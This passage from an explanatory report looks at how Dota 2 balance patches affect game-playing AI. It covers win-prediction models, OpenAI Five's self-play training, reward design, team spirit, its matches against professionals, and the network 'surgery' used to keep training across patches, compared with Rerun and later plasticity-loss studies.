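| Group abilities | Yes | Only if the ability changes group | Dota 2: AUC stayed at 0.85, but its meaning is unclear |

Simulation could in principle predict a patch's effects before anyone plays it. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* trains agents under the changed rules of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle game, and reports high accuracy. Applying this method to Dota 2 would require agents that can play the new version well, and training them would take far more computing power than retraining a draft model.

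Researchers could also try to predict Valve's balance changes. Cook and colleagues note that heroes are often buffed or nerfed in several consecutive patches until they reach the intended strength, and suggest that a program could learn such patterns. A simpler precaution would be to move every hero's estimated win rate slightly toward 50 percent when a patch arrives, since Valve tends to weaken heroes with high win rates and strengthen those with low ones.

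Version 7.42 is a good opportunity to run the cross-version test that Dota 2 lacks. Researchers could use public matches from 7.41 to train one model on hero identities and another on abilities, then test both on the first weeks of 7.42. They should also train new models on the same number of 7.42 matches and test them on later 7.42 matches. If the old models do badly and the new ones do well, the patch has made the old ones outdated. If all of them do badly, the new version may be harder to predict. Testing matches with heavily changed heroes separately would show whether the old models lose the most accuracy there.

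## What OpenAI Five learned to play, and under which restrictions

Unlike the prediction models described so far, which learn from matches that people have played, OpenAI Five learned by playing against copies of itself. OpenAI (2019) reports that it trained on about 45,000 years of play over ten months. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, but it played only 17 heroes and a script bought its items, so it is debatable how much of Dota 2 it had mastered.

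### Why OpenAI chose Dota 2

OpenAI wanted a problem that seemed too hard for existing reinforcement learning methods, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The company expected Dota 2 to require new algorithms, but a known one was enough when it ran on far more computing power.

A match of Dota 2 involves many more decisions than a game of chess or Go, and each team sees only part of the map. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute match required about 20,000 decisions (45 × 60 × 30 / 4). In the table, the chess and Go figures come from a post that OpenAI published in June 2018. The Dota 2 figures for observed values and actions come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues,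 2019), which describes the finished system.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game | under 40 | under 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values describing the situation | about 70 | about 400 | about 16,000 |
| Available actions | 35 | 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Hidden information | No | No | Yes |

The number of actions makes the game look somewhat harder than it is, because many actions are nearly identical, such as casting the same spell at two neighboring points. In 2018 OpenAI counted only about 1,000 valid actions at a typical moment, excluding choices of position.

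### From game state to action

The agent received its 16,000 values through Valve's scripting interface. They included the position, health and attack damage of up to 189 units, such as heroes, creeps and buildings. Learning from screen images would have taken many times more computing power, because the computers would have had to draw every training game. The values contained only information a human player could have found, and for an enemy hero out of sight, the agent received the values its team had last seen. But the agent received all this information at once, while a person has to click through menus to check some of it.

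The first layers of the neural network condensed these values into one list. A recurrent network then combined the list with information from earlier in the game, so the agent could use information it could no longer see. Five copies of the network ran side by side, one for each hero, with identical weights and almost identical inputs. Each copy also received a description of the hero it controlled. The copies did not send each other messages, but one processing step pooled part of the information from all five.

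Each copy then chose a type of action, such as moving or casting a certain spell, and filled in the details. For Shrapnel, an attack by the hero Sniper that covers an area, the details were a delay of up to three frames, a unit to aim near, and a point on a 9-by-9 grid around that unit. With at most 30 types of action, the number of combinations could not exceed

30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

Most of the agent's actions were unavailable at any given moment, for instance because a spell was still recharging. The final agent took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test. The June 2018 version took only 80, so faster reflexes are a weaker explanation for the later wins than for the early ones.

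### Learning by self-play

OpenAI Five started with random weights, and in its first games the heroes wandered around the map. It improved through self-play, which means training on games against copies of itself, with 80 percent of games against its current version and 20 percent against older ones.

Playing against older versions of itself helped guard against the agent forgetting what it had learned. An agent that faced only its latest version could learn to beat Rock, then Paper, then Scissors, and forget at each step how to handle the others. OpenAI gave every stored version a score, which fell whenever the current agent beat that version, and picked versions with higher scores more often, so the agent kept practicing against opponents it still struggled to beat.

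In March 2017, OpenAI's first agent, which played one-on-one and had trained only by self-play, beat computer-controlled opponents but did badly against humans. It began to beat humans after OpenAI randomized the health, speed and starting level of units during training. OpenAI Five trained with similar variations. These may also have made it less sensitive to small balance patches, since its training had included heroes with slightly different stats, but Berner and colleagues did not test this.

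Randomization also helped the agent learn behaviors it would otherwise have avoided. Roshan, a powerful monster that teams can kill for a reward, easily beats weak players. An agent that always lost to Roshan early in training would learn to stay away, and might keep doing so even after it became strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that even a weak agent occasionally killed it.

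Many decisions in Dota 2 pay off only minutes later. The training method gave less weight to distant rewards, with the decline set by a time scale: a reward one time scale away counted for about 37 percent of an immediate one. OpenAI lengthened this time scale from one minute to 14. When the researchers continued training an already skilled agent with different time scales, longer ones produced better players, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes).

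### Rewards and team spirit

If winning were the only reward, the agent would have to learn which of its 20,000 decisions had led to the win. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for things that players generally consider good.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
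| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already brought a large reward. A kill worth 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, would earn 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams could not both gain reward by collecting gold without fighting. It also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play, because heroes earn far more late in a match. At 30 minutes, a reward was worth 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of its original value.

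These rewards built human judgments about how to play into the agent's training, even though it never studied human matches. Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment to see how much the agent needed them. They rated agents with TrueSkill, which estimates skill from wins and losses. On their scale, random play scores 0, and a gap of 8.3 points means that the better agent wins about 80 percent of the time. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing reached 155, well above the roughly 105 of a handwritten script that beats beginners, but far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. It also learned much more slowly than an agent with the full set of rewards.

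The added rewards created a problem of their own. A support who dies to save the carry loses a point, although the team may gain from it. OpenAI dealt with this through a setting it called team spirit, written *τ*, which determines how much of the reward teammates share. If hero *i* earns *ρ*ᵢ and the average for the five heroes is *ρ̄*, the hero receives

*r*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*)*ρ*ᵢ + *τρ̄*

Suppose a support gets a reward of -1 for dying while holding back the enemy, and this lets the carry earn 5 and the middle-lane hero earn 1. The other two heroes earn nothing, so the five rewards add up to 5 and the average is 1.

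| Hero | *τ* = 0 | *τ* = 0.5 | *τ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle-lane hero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other two | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Support who dies | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If all five heroes would have earned nothing without the sacrifice, the support benefits from it only when team spirit, *τ*, is above 0.5. When *τ* is 1, each hero benefits equally from anything that helps the team.

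Sharing all rewards from the start makes learning harder because a hero is rewarded for what its teammates did while it wandered. OpenAI raised *τ* gradually from 0.3 to 1. In short experiments, agents with no sharing learned fastest at first, and agents with *τ* at 0.5 did best soon afterwards.

### Matches against professionals

OpenAI tested the agent against strong human teams throughout its training. The table leaves out four wins over OpenAI staff and audience members in June 2018.

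| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2 | 1 | Five couriers; the audience drafted in the lost game |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 | Five couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 | One courier; preset line-ups |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 | Two games with preset line-ups |
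| 16 January 2019 | SG e-sports | 4 | 0 | One preset line-up; two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 | Drafted |

The two defeats in late August were at The International. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. In earlier matches, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept delivering healing items, so the agent's heroes could attack almost without pause. Many observers felt this was no longer real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single courier that enemies could kill, and the agent had only six days to train with it before the games. OpenAI did not blame the change for the losses, but the two games can't show whether the change contributed, because the opponents were also much better than the commentators.

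By April 2019 the agent had used eight times as much computing power for training as its August 2018 version, mostly because it trained for longer. It beat that version in 99.9 percent of games, although OpenAI notes that the comparison favors the newer agent because the older one had trained on an earlier patch.

OG had won The International in 2018, but the machine-learning blogger Irpan (2019) notes that one ranking placed the team only 11th by the time of the match. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unorthodox line-up, with Riki in the middle lane, to exploit the bots' supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play. OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

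The agent had won its last 12 games against four professional teams, which would happen only once in 4,096 tries if the sides were equal. A 2–0 result alone is weak evidence, since a team beats an equal opponent twice in a row a quarter of the time. In five of the 12 games, the agent had no drafting advantage because the line-ups were preset or both sides had the same heroes. Under these rules, it was clearly better than the professional teams it met.

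OpenAI Five played differently from human teams. Early versions grouped up for large fights and either won within 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. The later agent gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as people do, and avoided fights when it was behind. It still moved heroes between lanes more often than human teams, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth it, and used items and powerful abilities that people tend to save.

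After the match, OG player N0tail said that his team would win at least one game out of five, and that after 50 games "we'd start winning very very reliably". OpenAI never let a professional team play OpenAI Five that many times, but it did let the public play against it.

### The public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games against human teams, or 99.4 percent. OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some as soon as the draft went badly. Without these, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent. Excluding them all is probably too strict, since most people who quit were losing, though a few quit for technical or personal reasons.

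Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reports 35,466 cooperative games, in which people and agents played on the same team. OpenAI had trained the agent only alongside copies of itself and was surprised at how well it cooperated with people.

Of the 3,193 teams that played the agent, 29 beat it, winning 42 games in total. So 13 of those wins went to teams that had already beaten it, which suggests that at least one team had found a method for doing so. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have worked out the best strategy, though it wrongly gives the number of winning teams as 42, which is the number of games won. If the other 27 teams won one game each, those two won 15 between them.

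Berner and colleagues do not describe how the 42 games went, but other sources contain some hints. ONE Esports reports that players traded ideas for exploiting the agent on Reddit and Discord. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", and named invisibility as something the agent could still learn to handle. Before the games opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would find an unusual strategy the agent couldn't cope with. The wins support that prediction, but only 29 of 3,193 teams won, and the event lasted only four days.

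### What the restrictions removed

The match against OG left out large parts of normal Dota 2.

| Part of the game | Rule in the match against OG |
|---|---|
| Heroes | 17 of 117, for both teams |
| Illusions and summoned creatures | None |
| Items | Certain items barred; OG chose from the rest, while a script bought the agent's |
| Ability upgrades | OG chose freely; the agent followed a fixed order |
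| Agent's couriers | Controlled by a script |

Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* explains that illusions and summons were banned because the system couldn't handle the extra units. The agent also couldn't use items that let a player control several units at once. That removed a style of play, including that of heroes such as Phantom Lancer and Meepo. OpenAI had trained the agent with 18 heroes but dropped Lich from the pool after patch 7.20 changed his abilities.

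Critics argue that these rules took away much of the game's strategy. Irpan was disappointed by the small hero pool because an agent cannot discover anything about heroes it never plays, and what it learns about the others may not hold in the full game, where a tactic that works against 16 possible opposing heroes may fail badly against one of the hundred that were left out. The restrictions also made much of OG's experience useless, while the agent had trained only on the same few heroes.

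The small hero pool also allowed a shortcut in drafting, an ability OpenAI revealed in August 2018. The agent trained with random line-ups and learned to estimate its chance of winning from the state of the game. OpenAI used these estimates to rate all 4.9 million possible line-ups in advance. At each turn, the drafting program picked the hero that gave the agent the best chance of winning, assuming its opponents made the best picks in reply. In the first game against OG, the agent's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after the humans' first pick.

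This method quickly becomes impractical, since even 25 heroes allow 824 million line-ups. The estimates also reflect how well the agent plays each hero. The agent rated Earthshaker low because it had trouble with the geometry of his Fissure ability, so a captain couldn't conclude from the rating that he was weak.

Scripted item purchases simplified the game for OpenAI Five but also handicapped it. For each hero, the agent worked through a fixed shopping list, whatever the other team was doing. It never had to learn how to choose items, which players consider an important part of strategy, for example when they buy Diffusal Blade against Medusa. But it also couldn't adapt its items as OG could, and Berner and colleagues believe it would have played better if it had made these decisions itself. They saw no reason to change the system once it was beating the best players.

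The script also gave the agent human knowledge about which items to buy. Berner and colleagues thank the writer of popular Dota 2 guides for item lists, and during training they varied the lists using records of what people usually buy. DeepMind's AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II from the same period, learned comparable decisions partly from statistics on human replays. The win over OG is therefore good evidence that self-play can teach movement, fighting and teamwork, but little evidence that it can teach item choice.

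### The experiment with 80 heroes

OpenAI's answer to the complaint about heroes was an experiment. Berner and colleagues trained agents with hero pools of different sizes and compared how much training each needed to reach the same TrueSkill rating. They defined the speedup as

speedup = training needed with 17 heroes / training needed with the larger pool

With 80 heroes the speedup was about 0.8, so the agent learned about 20 percent more slowly. OpenAI concluded that the larger pool would require about 20 percent more training, but by its own formula the agent would need 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much, or 25 percent more.

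The researchers tested every agent on the same five heroes. With a pool of 17 heroes, each hero appears in 59 percent of training games, but with a pool of 80 it appears in only 12.5 percent. The agent trained with 80 heroes had far less practice with the five test heroes but still learned to play them almost as fast. Most of what it learned early on, such as when to retreat or how to collect gold, must carry over from one hero to another.

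The test games included none of the other 75 heroes, so the experiment didn't measure how well the agent played them. It also covered only the early part of training, up to a rating of 175, roughly 80 points below the version that beat OG. Each run lasted about a week and used an eighth of the computing scale of Rerun, a later agent that OpenAI trained from scratch. At that level an agent is still learning basics that every hero needs. Details of particular match-ups probably matter more among experts, so extra heroes may well slow learning more later in training, a possibility that Berner and colleagues acknowledge.

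After The International in 2018, OpenAI spent several weeks training OpenAI Five with pools of up to 25 heroes. Its play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI had not found out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents or more training time.

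The two results don't strictly contradict each other. In the 80-hero experiment the agent learned every hero from the beginning, while the 25-hero agent had to learn new heroes in games where it already played the old ones at a high level. OpenAI compared the second case to a person learning a hero that everyone else has mastered. An agent that handles the whole game would also need to learn heroes this way, because Valve keeps adding them.

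### Later agents

OpenAI retired the agent as a competitor in April 2019, and other groups continued with similar games. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ye and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent trained agents for Honor of Kings, which, like Dota 2, is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game. They used a larger pool of heroes than OpenAI had. Honor of Kings has different heroes and items, however, so success there doesn't show how much training a full hero pool would require in Dota 2.

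More recently, interest has turned to general-purpose models, which haven't spent months training on a single game. On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot offered to discuss the match. No such match appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

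The proposed rules would remove some of the advantages OpenAI Five had. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and its reactions and clicks would be no faster than a person's. Musk also said the model was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. A model that could do this might read Valve's patch notes and adjust before its first match on a new version. OpenAI Five could not read them, so it had to learn every patch's effects by playing.

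## How OpenAI Five kept training while the game changed

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, while Valve kept patching Dota 2. Starting again after each patch would have been too slow, because training an agent to professional level took about two months. OpenAI instead used a method it called surgery, which meant editing the trained network and continuing from there. This let the agent move to a new version of the game eight days before it beat OG. But a second agent, which OpenAI trained from scratch on that version, became much stronger with far less computing power.

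### Valve's changes and OpenAI's own

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists 15 dates on which OpenAI made major changes to the agent or its game. Only three of them involved a new version of the game from Valve. On the other 12, OpenAI mostly gave the agent new information, such as the time until Roshan would reappear, or new things to do, such as using an item called Bottle. The table shows some of the changes and the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after each.

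| Date | Change | Whose change | Parameters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | Version 7.19 | Valve | 43.6 million |
| 26 August 2018 | Recurrent layer doubled in size | OpenAI | 156.7 million |
| 28 November 2018 | Divine Rapier allowed | OpenAI | 156.2 million |
| 14 December 2018 | Agent controls buyback | OpenAI | 157.7 million |
| 20 December 2018 | Version 7.20 | Valve | 157.7 million |
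| 5 April 2019 | Version 7.21 | Valve | 158.5 million |

The updates for the three new versions added about 158,000 parameters, or 0.1 percent of the final total. The number of added parameters is a poor measure of how much the game changed, because Valve can alter the damage of every spell without requiring any new ones. Hotspawn (2019) counted changes to 112 of the game's 116 heroes in patch 7.21, so the patch must have changed at least 13 of the agent's 17 heroes.

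OpenAI adopted patches late and skipped some. On 30 January, Rondina (2019) reported the release of 7.21 in *Creep gold and movement speed change in Dota patch*. Two days later, the agent beat the professional team Alliance on version 7.20d. OpenAI changed versions on 5 April, more than nine weeks after Rondina's report. It moved the agent straight from the 7.20 series to 7.21d, which gabhernandez (2019) had described on 26 March in *Valve releases patch 7.21d following conclusion of Stockholm major*.

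In an April 2019 Reddit discussion, nadipity and other members of the OpenAI team explained that Valve had supplied frozen builds, copies of the game that would not change, so OpenAI could wait to upgrade. Upgrading took time, and the team wanted to choose when to do it.

The agent trained for only about 180 days of the ten months, because OpenAI often had to restart or go back to an earlier saved copy. In the weeks before the match against OG, training became unstable and the team undid many recent changes, including one that had let the agent move items in and out of its backpack. Between 23 January and 5 April, the version of the run that OpenAI kept advanced by only 8,885 training iterations. The team said on Reddit that each iteration took about one minute, which works out to about six days of training in ten weeks.

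### How surgery works

An agent's policy, π, turns an observation *o* into a probability for each possible action. When OpenAI only made the network larger, it required the new policy to match the old one exactly:

π_new(*o*) = π_old(*o*) for every *o*

Adding an input changes the observations themselves, so the comparison has to start from the state of the game, *s*. If *E* is the program that turns this state into a list of numbers for the network, the requirement becomes

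π_new(*E*_new(*s*)) = π_old(*E*_old(*s*)) for every *s*

When OpenAI added a new input to the network, it set every weight on that input to zero. Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs, a hero's health (0.8) and its distance from the nearest enemy (0.4). OpenAI then adds a third input, the time until runes appear (0.7). Runes are power-ups that heroes can collect on the map.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
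|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.6 |
| New weights of zero | 1.2 + 0 × 0.7 = 1.2 | 1.6 + 0 × 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Random new weights | 1.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.25 | 1.6 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2 |

When the new weights start at zero, the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so the agent plays as it did. Random weights would make it suddenly play badly, and the large corrections that followed could destroy what it had learned.

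The new weights don't stay at zero. In the simplest form of training, a weight changes by minus the learning rate, times the error signal at its unit, times its input. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the error signals are −0.2 and 0.1, the two new weights become

−0.1 × (−0.2) × 0.7 = 0.014 and −0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.007

and the agent begins to use the rune timer.

To add units instead of inputs, OpenAI gave each new unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit initially had no effect on the next layer. The incoming weights had to be random because new units that started out identical would receive the same corrections and stay identical.

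This method could not double the recurrent layer, because the layer's output feeds back into itself. Random weights on the new units would disturb the old units, while zeros would leave the new units identical to each other. OpenAI used small random weights, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably reduce the agent's TrueSkill rating.

Removing an input is harder than adding one. Deleting the distance input from the example would change the first unit from 1.2 to 1.6 and the second from 1.6 to 0.4, which would change the network's behavior. OpenAI therefore usually kept outdated inputs and fixed them at a constant value. It did remove some obsolete inputs on two dates in the autumn of 2018, and the network shrank slightly both times.

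Numbers left over from a short experiment seem to have made the agent weaker. OpenAI had briefly varied team spirit, the share of rewards that teammates pool, from game to game, and used 128 extra numbers to indicate the current setting. These numbers stayed in the network after the experiment ended. A team member later found that with all of them set to zero, the agent won about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same numbers always made it worse. Berner and colleagues think training didn't find this improvement because it hardly affected the smaller rewards that guide learning, but they don't know why setting the numbers to zero helped.

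Surgery could also go wrong without any error message. In the Reddit discussion, one of nadipity's colleagues recalled many cases in which the agent behaved very strangely after a restart. In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated the step of finding which weights each input affects. They added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, and their program found every affected weight and transferred 98.68 percent of the parameters. The faster of their two methods took 38 seconds. They did not measure how well the network played afterwards.

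### Introducing new rules

Surgery preserves an agent's behavior, but after a patch the same behavior may be a mistake. If Valve cuts a spell's damage by a third, the edited network still casts it in the same situations.

Berner and colleagues found that the old policy played well enough on a new version of Dota 2 to adapt smoothly. Its inputs probably helped, because they included each unit's current health and attack damage as well as the heroes' identities. If a patch lowered a hero's health, the agent received the new value from the first game.

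Changes to what the agent controlled could do more harm. Buyback lets a dead hero pay gold to return to life at once, and a script had decided when to use it. When OpenAI first gave this decision to the agent, it made worse choices than the script. Every hero in its training games was misusing buyback, so the agent began to change its whole strategy to suit those games, and its overall skill fell. It would probably have recovered, but only by repeating a lot of expensive training.

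OpenAI introduced changes gradually, a method it called annealing. The share of training games that used a new rule or action started at zero and rose slowly to 100 percent. If the agent's rating fell along the way, OpenAI went back and tried again more slowly. A rule that made the game harder would not lower the rating by itself, because the agent's opponents played under it too.

Later work supports gradual change for a different reason. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to encode text with a cipher whose key kept changing. The network's accuracy dropped sharply after about 12 abrupt changes, but stayed nearly perfect when the share of examples using the new key rose in steps of 2 percent. Their method closely resembles OpenAI's, but each new key was unrelated to the last, whereas most of Dota 2 stays the same after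 a patch. The network also learned from correct answers rather than from playing a game.

After each surgery, OpenAI ran the system for several hours with a learning rate of zero, so the agent played but its weights did not change. The training method, Adam, uses a record of each weight's recent gradients to decide how far to move it, and this record needed time to adjust to the network's new shape. The delay also let the training games reach different stages. Just after a restart, every game is in its opening minutes, and training only on those would not represent Dota 2 as a whole.

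The agent practiced against stored earlier versions of itself, which also needed surgery to run on the new code. If surgery slightly damaged the current agent, training could repair it, but the stored versions no longer learned, so the same damage would weaken them permanently. Even after perfect surgery, they would not have trained under Valve's new rules, so a large patch probably made them easier to beat.

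### Rerun

To estimate how much surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch between May and July 2019. Rerun used the final network design and the final version of the game throughout. The table gives computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. The figures cover only the updates to the network, not the computation used to play the games.

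| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing power | 770 by the OG match | 150 |
| Games won against the other | under 2% | over 98% |

OpenAI stopped Rerun at that point, although it was still improving.

The argument for surgery is that OpenAI could not have trained Rerun in 2018. Rerun's settings came from ten months of experiments on OpenAI Five, and many of those experiments needed a strong agent. For example, an item that matters only to experts can't be tested on an agent still learning to walk down a lane. Surgery also meant that OpenAI always had a strong agent ready to play, which mattered for the OG match because eight days would have been far too short to train a new one.

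Berner and colleagues estimate that the project would have taken 40 months without surgery, multiplying about 20 major changes by the two months that Rerun took. They call this comparison naive because OpenAI would have made fewer changes if each had required starting over. The estimate also provides little information about Valve's patches. If Rerun's code had been available from the beginning, one initial run and a new run for each of the three Valve versions would have taken eight months, less than the actual project took.

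Training from scratch after a major patch may therefore be the better choice for a finished system, but it is too slow to keep up with small patches. In 2018 these came every two weeks, so an agent that took two months to train would have been about four patches behind when it was ready. A group with enough computing power could keep training the old agent through small patches while it trained a new one from scratch for the latest major version.

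The strongest argument against surgery is that OpenAI Five stopped improving at a level that Rerun passed. Continued training may have left the network less able to learn, but this comparison isn't enough to show that, because Rerun had better settings from the start and trained only on 7.21d, while OpenAI Five trained on that version for 17 days. Each was also run only once.

The order of learning also matters. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and anyone, including an enemy, can then pick it up. OpenAI added it five months into OpenAI Five's training without any obvious trouble. When OpenAI trained a new agent with every item available from the start, its rewards and rating began to fall as it used Rapiers. In a repeat of that run without Rapiers, the agent kept improving.

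Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit, the degree to which heroes share rewards, explains the difference. OpenAI Five was already sharing all rewards equally when it got the item, but the new agent was not. A hero's rewards can swing wildly when a Rapier changes hands, which may have kept the new agent from learning which situations were good. They did not test this explanation. Still, training through a changing game apparently helped OpenAI Five cope with an item that disrupted the agent trained from scratch.

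### The skill lost at each patch

OpenAI never reported how much worse the agent played on the first day of a new version, or how long it took to recover. Its published skill curve can't show this, because OpenAI rated every stored agent on version 7.21d, including agents from the summer of 2018 that had never trained on it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the older agents look weaker. The curve bends upwards around December 2018, when OpenAI added buyback control and moved training to version 7.20. Berner and colleagues think these changes contributed to the bend.

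Self-play win rates don't show whether OpenAI Five lost skill after a patch, because both teams are equally unprepared for the changes and each still wins half the time. Matches against humans come closer to a before-and-after test. In January 2019, the agent played SG e-sports twice on version 7.19 and twice on version 7.20. It won all four games in 24 to 28 minutes, so the results can't show a small loss of skill.

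Valve's frozen builds would have allowed a better test. On the day of a patch, OpenAI could have made two copies of the agent, trained one on the new version and the other on the old version for the same length of time, and then played them against each other on the new version. Because both copies would have had equal training, a win rate of, say, 80 percent for the first would show how much there was to relearn.

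### Data on the first day

Self-play has a large advantage over models of human players after a patch, because the agent can start producing matches as soon as it can run the new version. OpenAI reported an average of 250 years of play per day. At 45 minutes per match, that is about 2.9 million matches a day, more than 300 times the number of professional matches in the average version studied by Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues. In the eight days before the OG match, the same rate would have produced about 23 million matches on 7.21d.

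Matches against people would have added almost nothing to the training data. During the public games in April 2019, a member of nadipity's team said those games had not yet produced as much data as one training iteration, or about a minute's worth.

OpenAI's delay came from preparing the software. The team had to add inputs and actions for new items and abilities, then check that each surgery had worked. Researchers who train on a fan-made copy of a game must also wait for somebody to update the copy. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) describes this problem for a card game whose patches changed how scoring works. Agents trained in outdated copies learned strategies that failed in the current game, a problem the researchers call version drift.

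Self-play also can't replace all human data. It shows how well the agent can play a changed hero, but not whether people will pick that hero, so a model that predicts their picks has to wait until people have played with the change. An agent can also become too used to opponents like itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that skill from self-play may fail when the other players or the rules change.

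### Later research on the same problem

OpenAI Five may have suffered from loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a cause of performance plateaus. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) explains that game-playing agents are especially vulnerable because their training data change both when the rules change and when the agent starts playing differently. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the problem in the family of methods that OpenAI Five used, in which an agent learns from games it has just played.

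*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern test. It followed SpireZero, an agent trained on the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2, through two real patches. SpireZero used the same learning algorithm as OpenAI Five but needed no surgery for new cards, because its network had spare entries for new names. Since the agent played against the game rather than against itself, the researchers could use its win rate to measure how much skill it lost with each patch. They could also undo single changes to find the cause of a drop.

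| | Version 0.113 | Version 0.114 |
|---|---|---|
| Character most affected | Ironclad | Fool |
| Fall in win rate | 10 points | 34 points (55% to 21%) |
| Cause | Almost entirely one card | 40 cards, none worth more than a few points |
| Recovery | Complete in 3 to 5 hours | 10 points after 300 million decisions |

At its usual speed, SpireZero takes between 10 and 28 hours to make 300 million decisions. The agent regained its lost skill with the Fool no faster than it had first learned the character, so its earlier training gave it no visible head start. The number of changes was a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. Version 0.113 altered 57 cards, 69 relics and 35 monsters, but restoring one card recovered all of the Ironclad's lost points.

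Patch 7.21 changed nearly every Dota 2 hero and could have resembled either case. OpenAI said the agent adapted smoothly, but that could be true even if the agent had to relearn a great deal, because OpenAI had enough computing power for it to do so in eight days.

SpireZero also offers a possible reason for Rerun's success. An early version that trained with large learning steps lost much of its plasticity, and nearly half the network's units became inactive. Later versions changed their policy about a twentieth as much per step as is usual and showed no such damage. After 3.5 billion decisions, one of them adapted to a patch as quickly as a fresh network that had copied its behavior.

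Wang and colleagues propose that steps of the usual size may help explain why Rerun overtook OpenAI Five. This is plausible, especially because OpenAI repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand in the days before The International in 2018. But nobody has reported how many of OpenAI Five's units were inactive. Rerun also started with the same learning rate as OpenAI Five, so if large steps caused the damage, it must have come from using them for longer or from the changes made during training.

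SpireZero took much longer to start using things that had improved than to drop things that had become worse, because an agent that has stopped choosing something gets no evidence that it has become good. After version 0.113 weakened the card Forgotten Ritual, the agent's pick rate for it halved within 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The researchers then restored the original card and offered it to the agent 156 times, but the agent never took it. With further training, the card took 400 to 500 million decisions to regain half its former pick rate.

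Valve regularly strengthens heroes and items that players neglect, so an agent that picked its own heroes and items could miss many of these buffs. OpenAI Five avoided much of this problem because its training games used random heroes and a script bought its items, with random variations. It therefore kept playing with heroes and items even if they had done poorly before.
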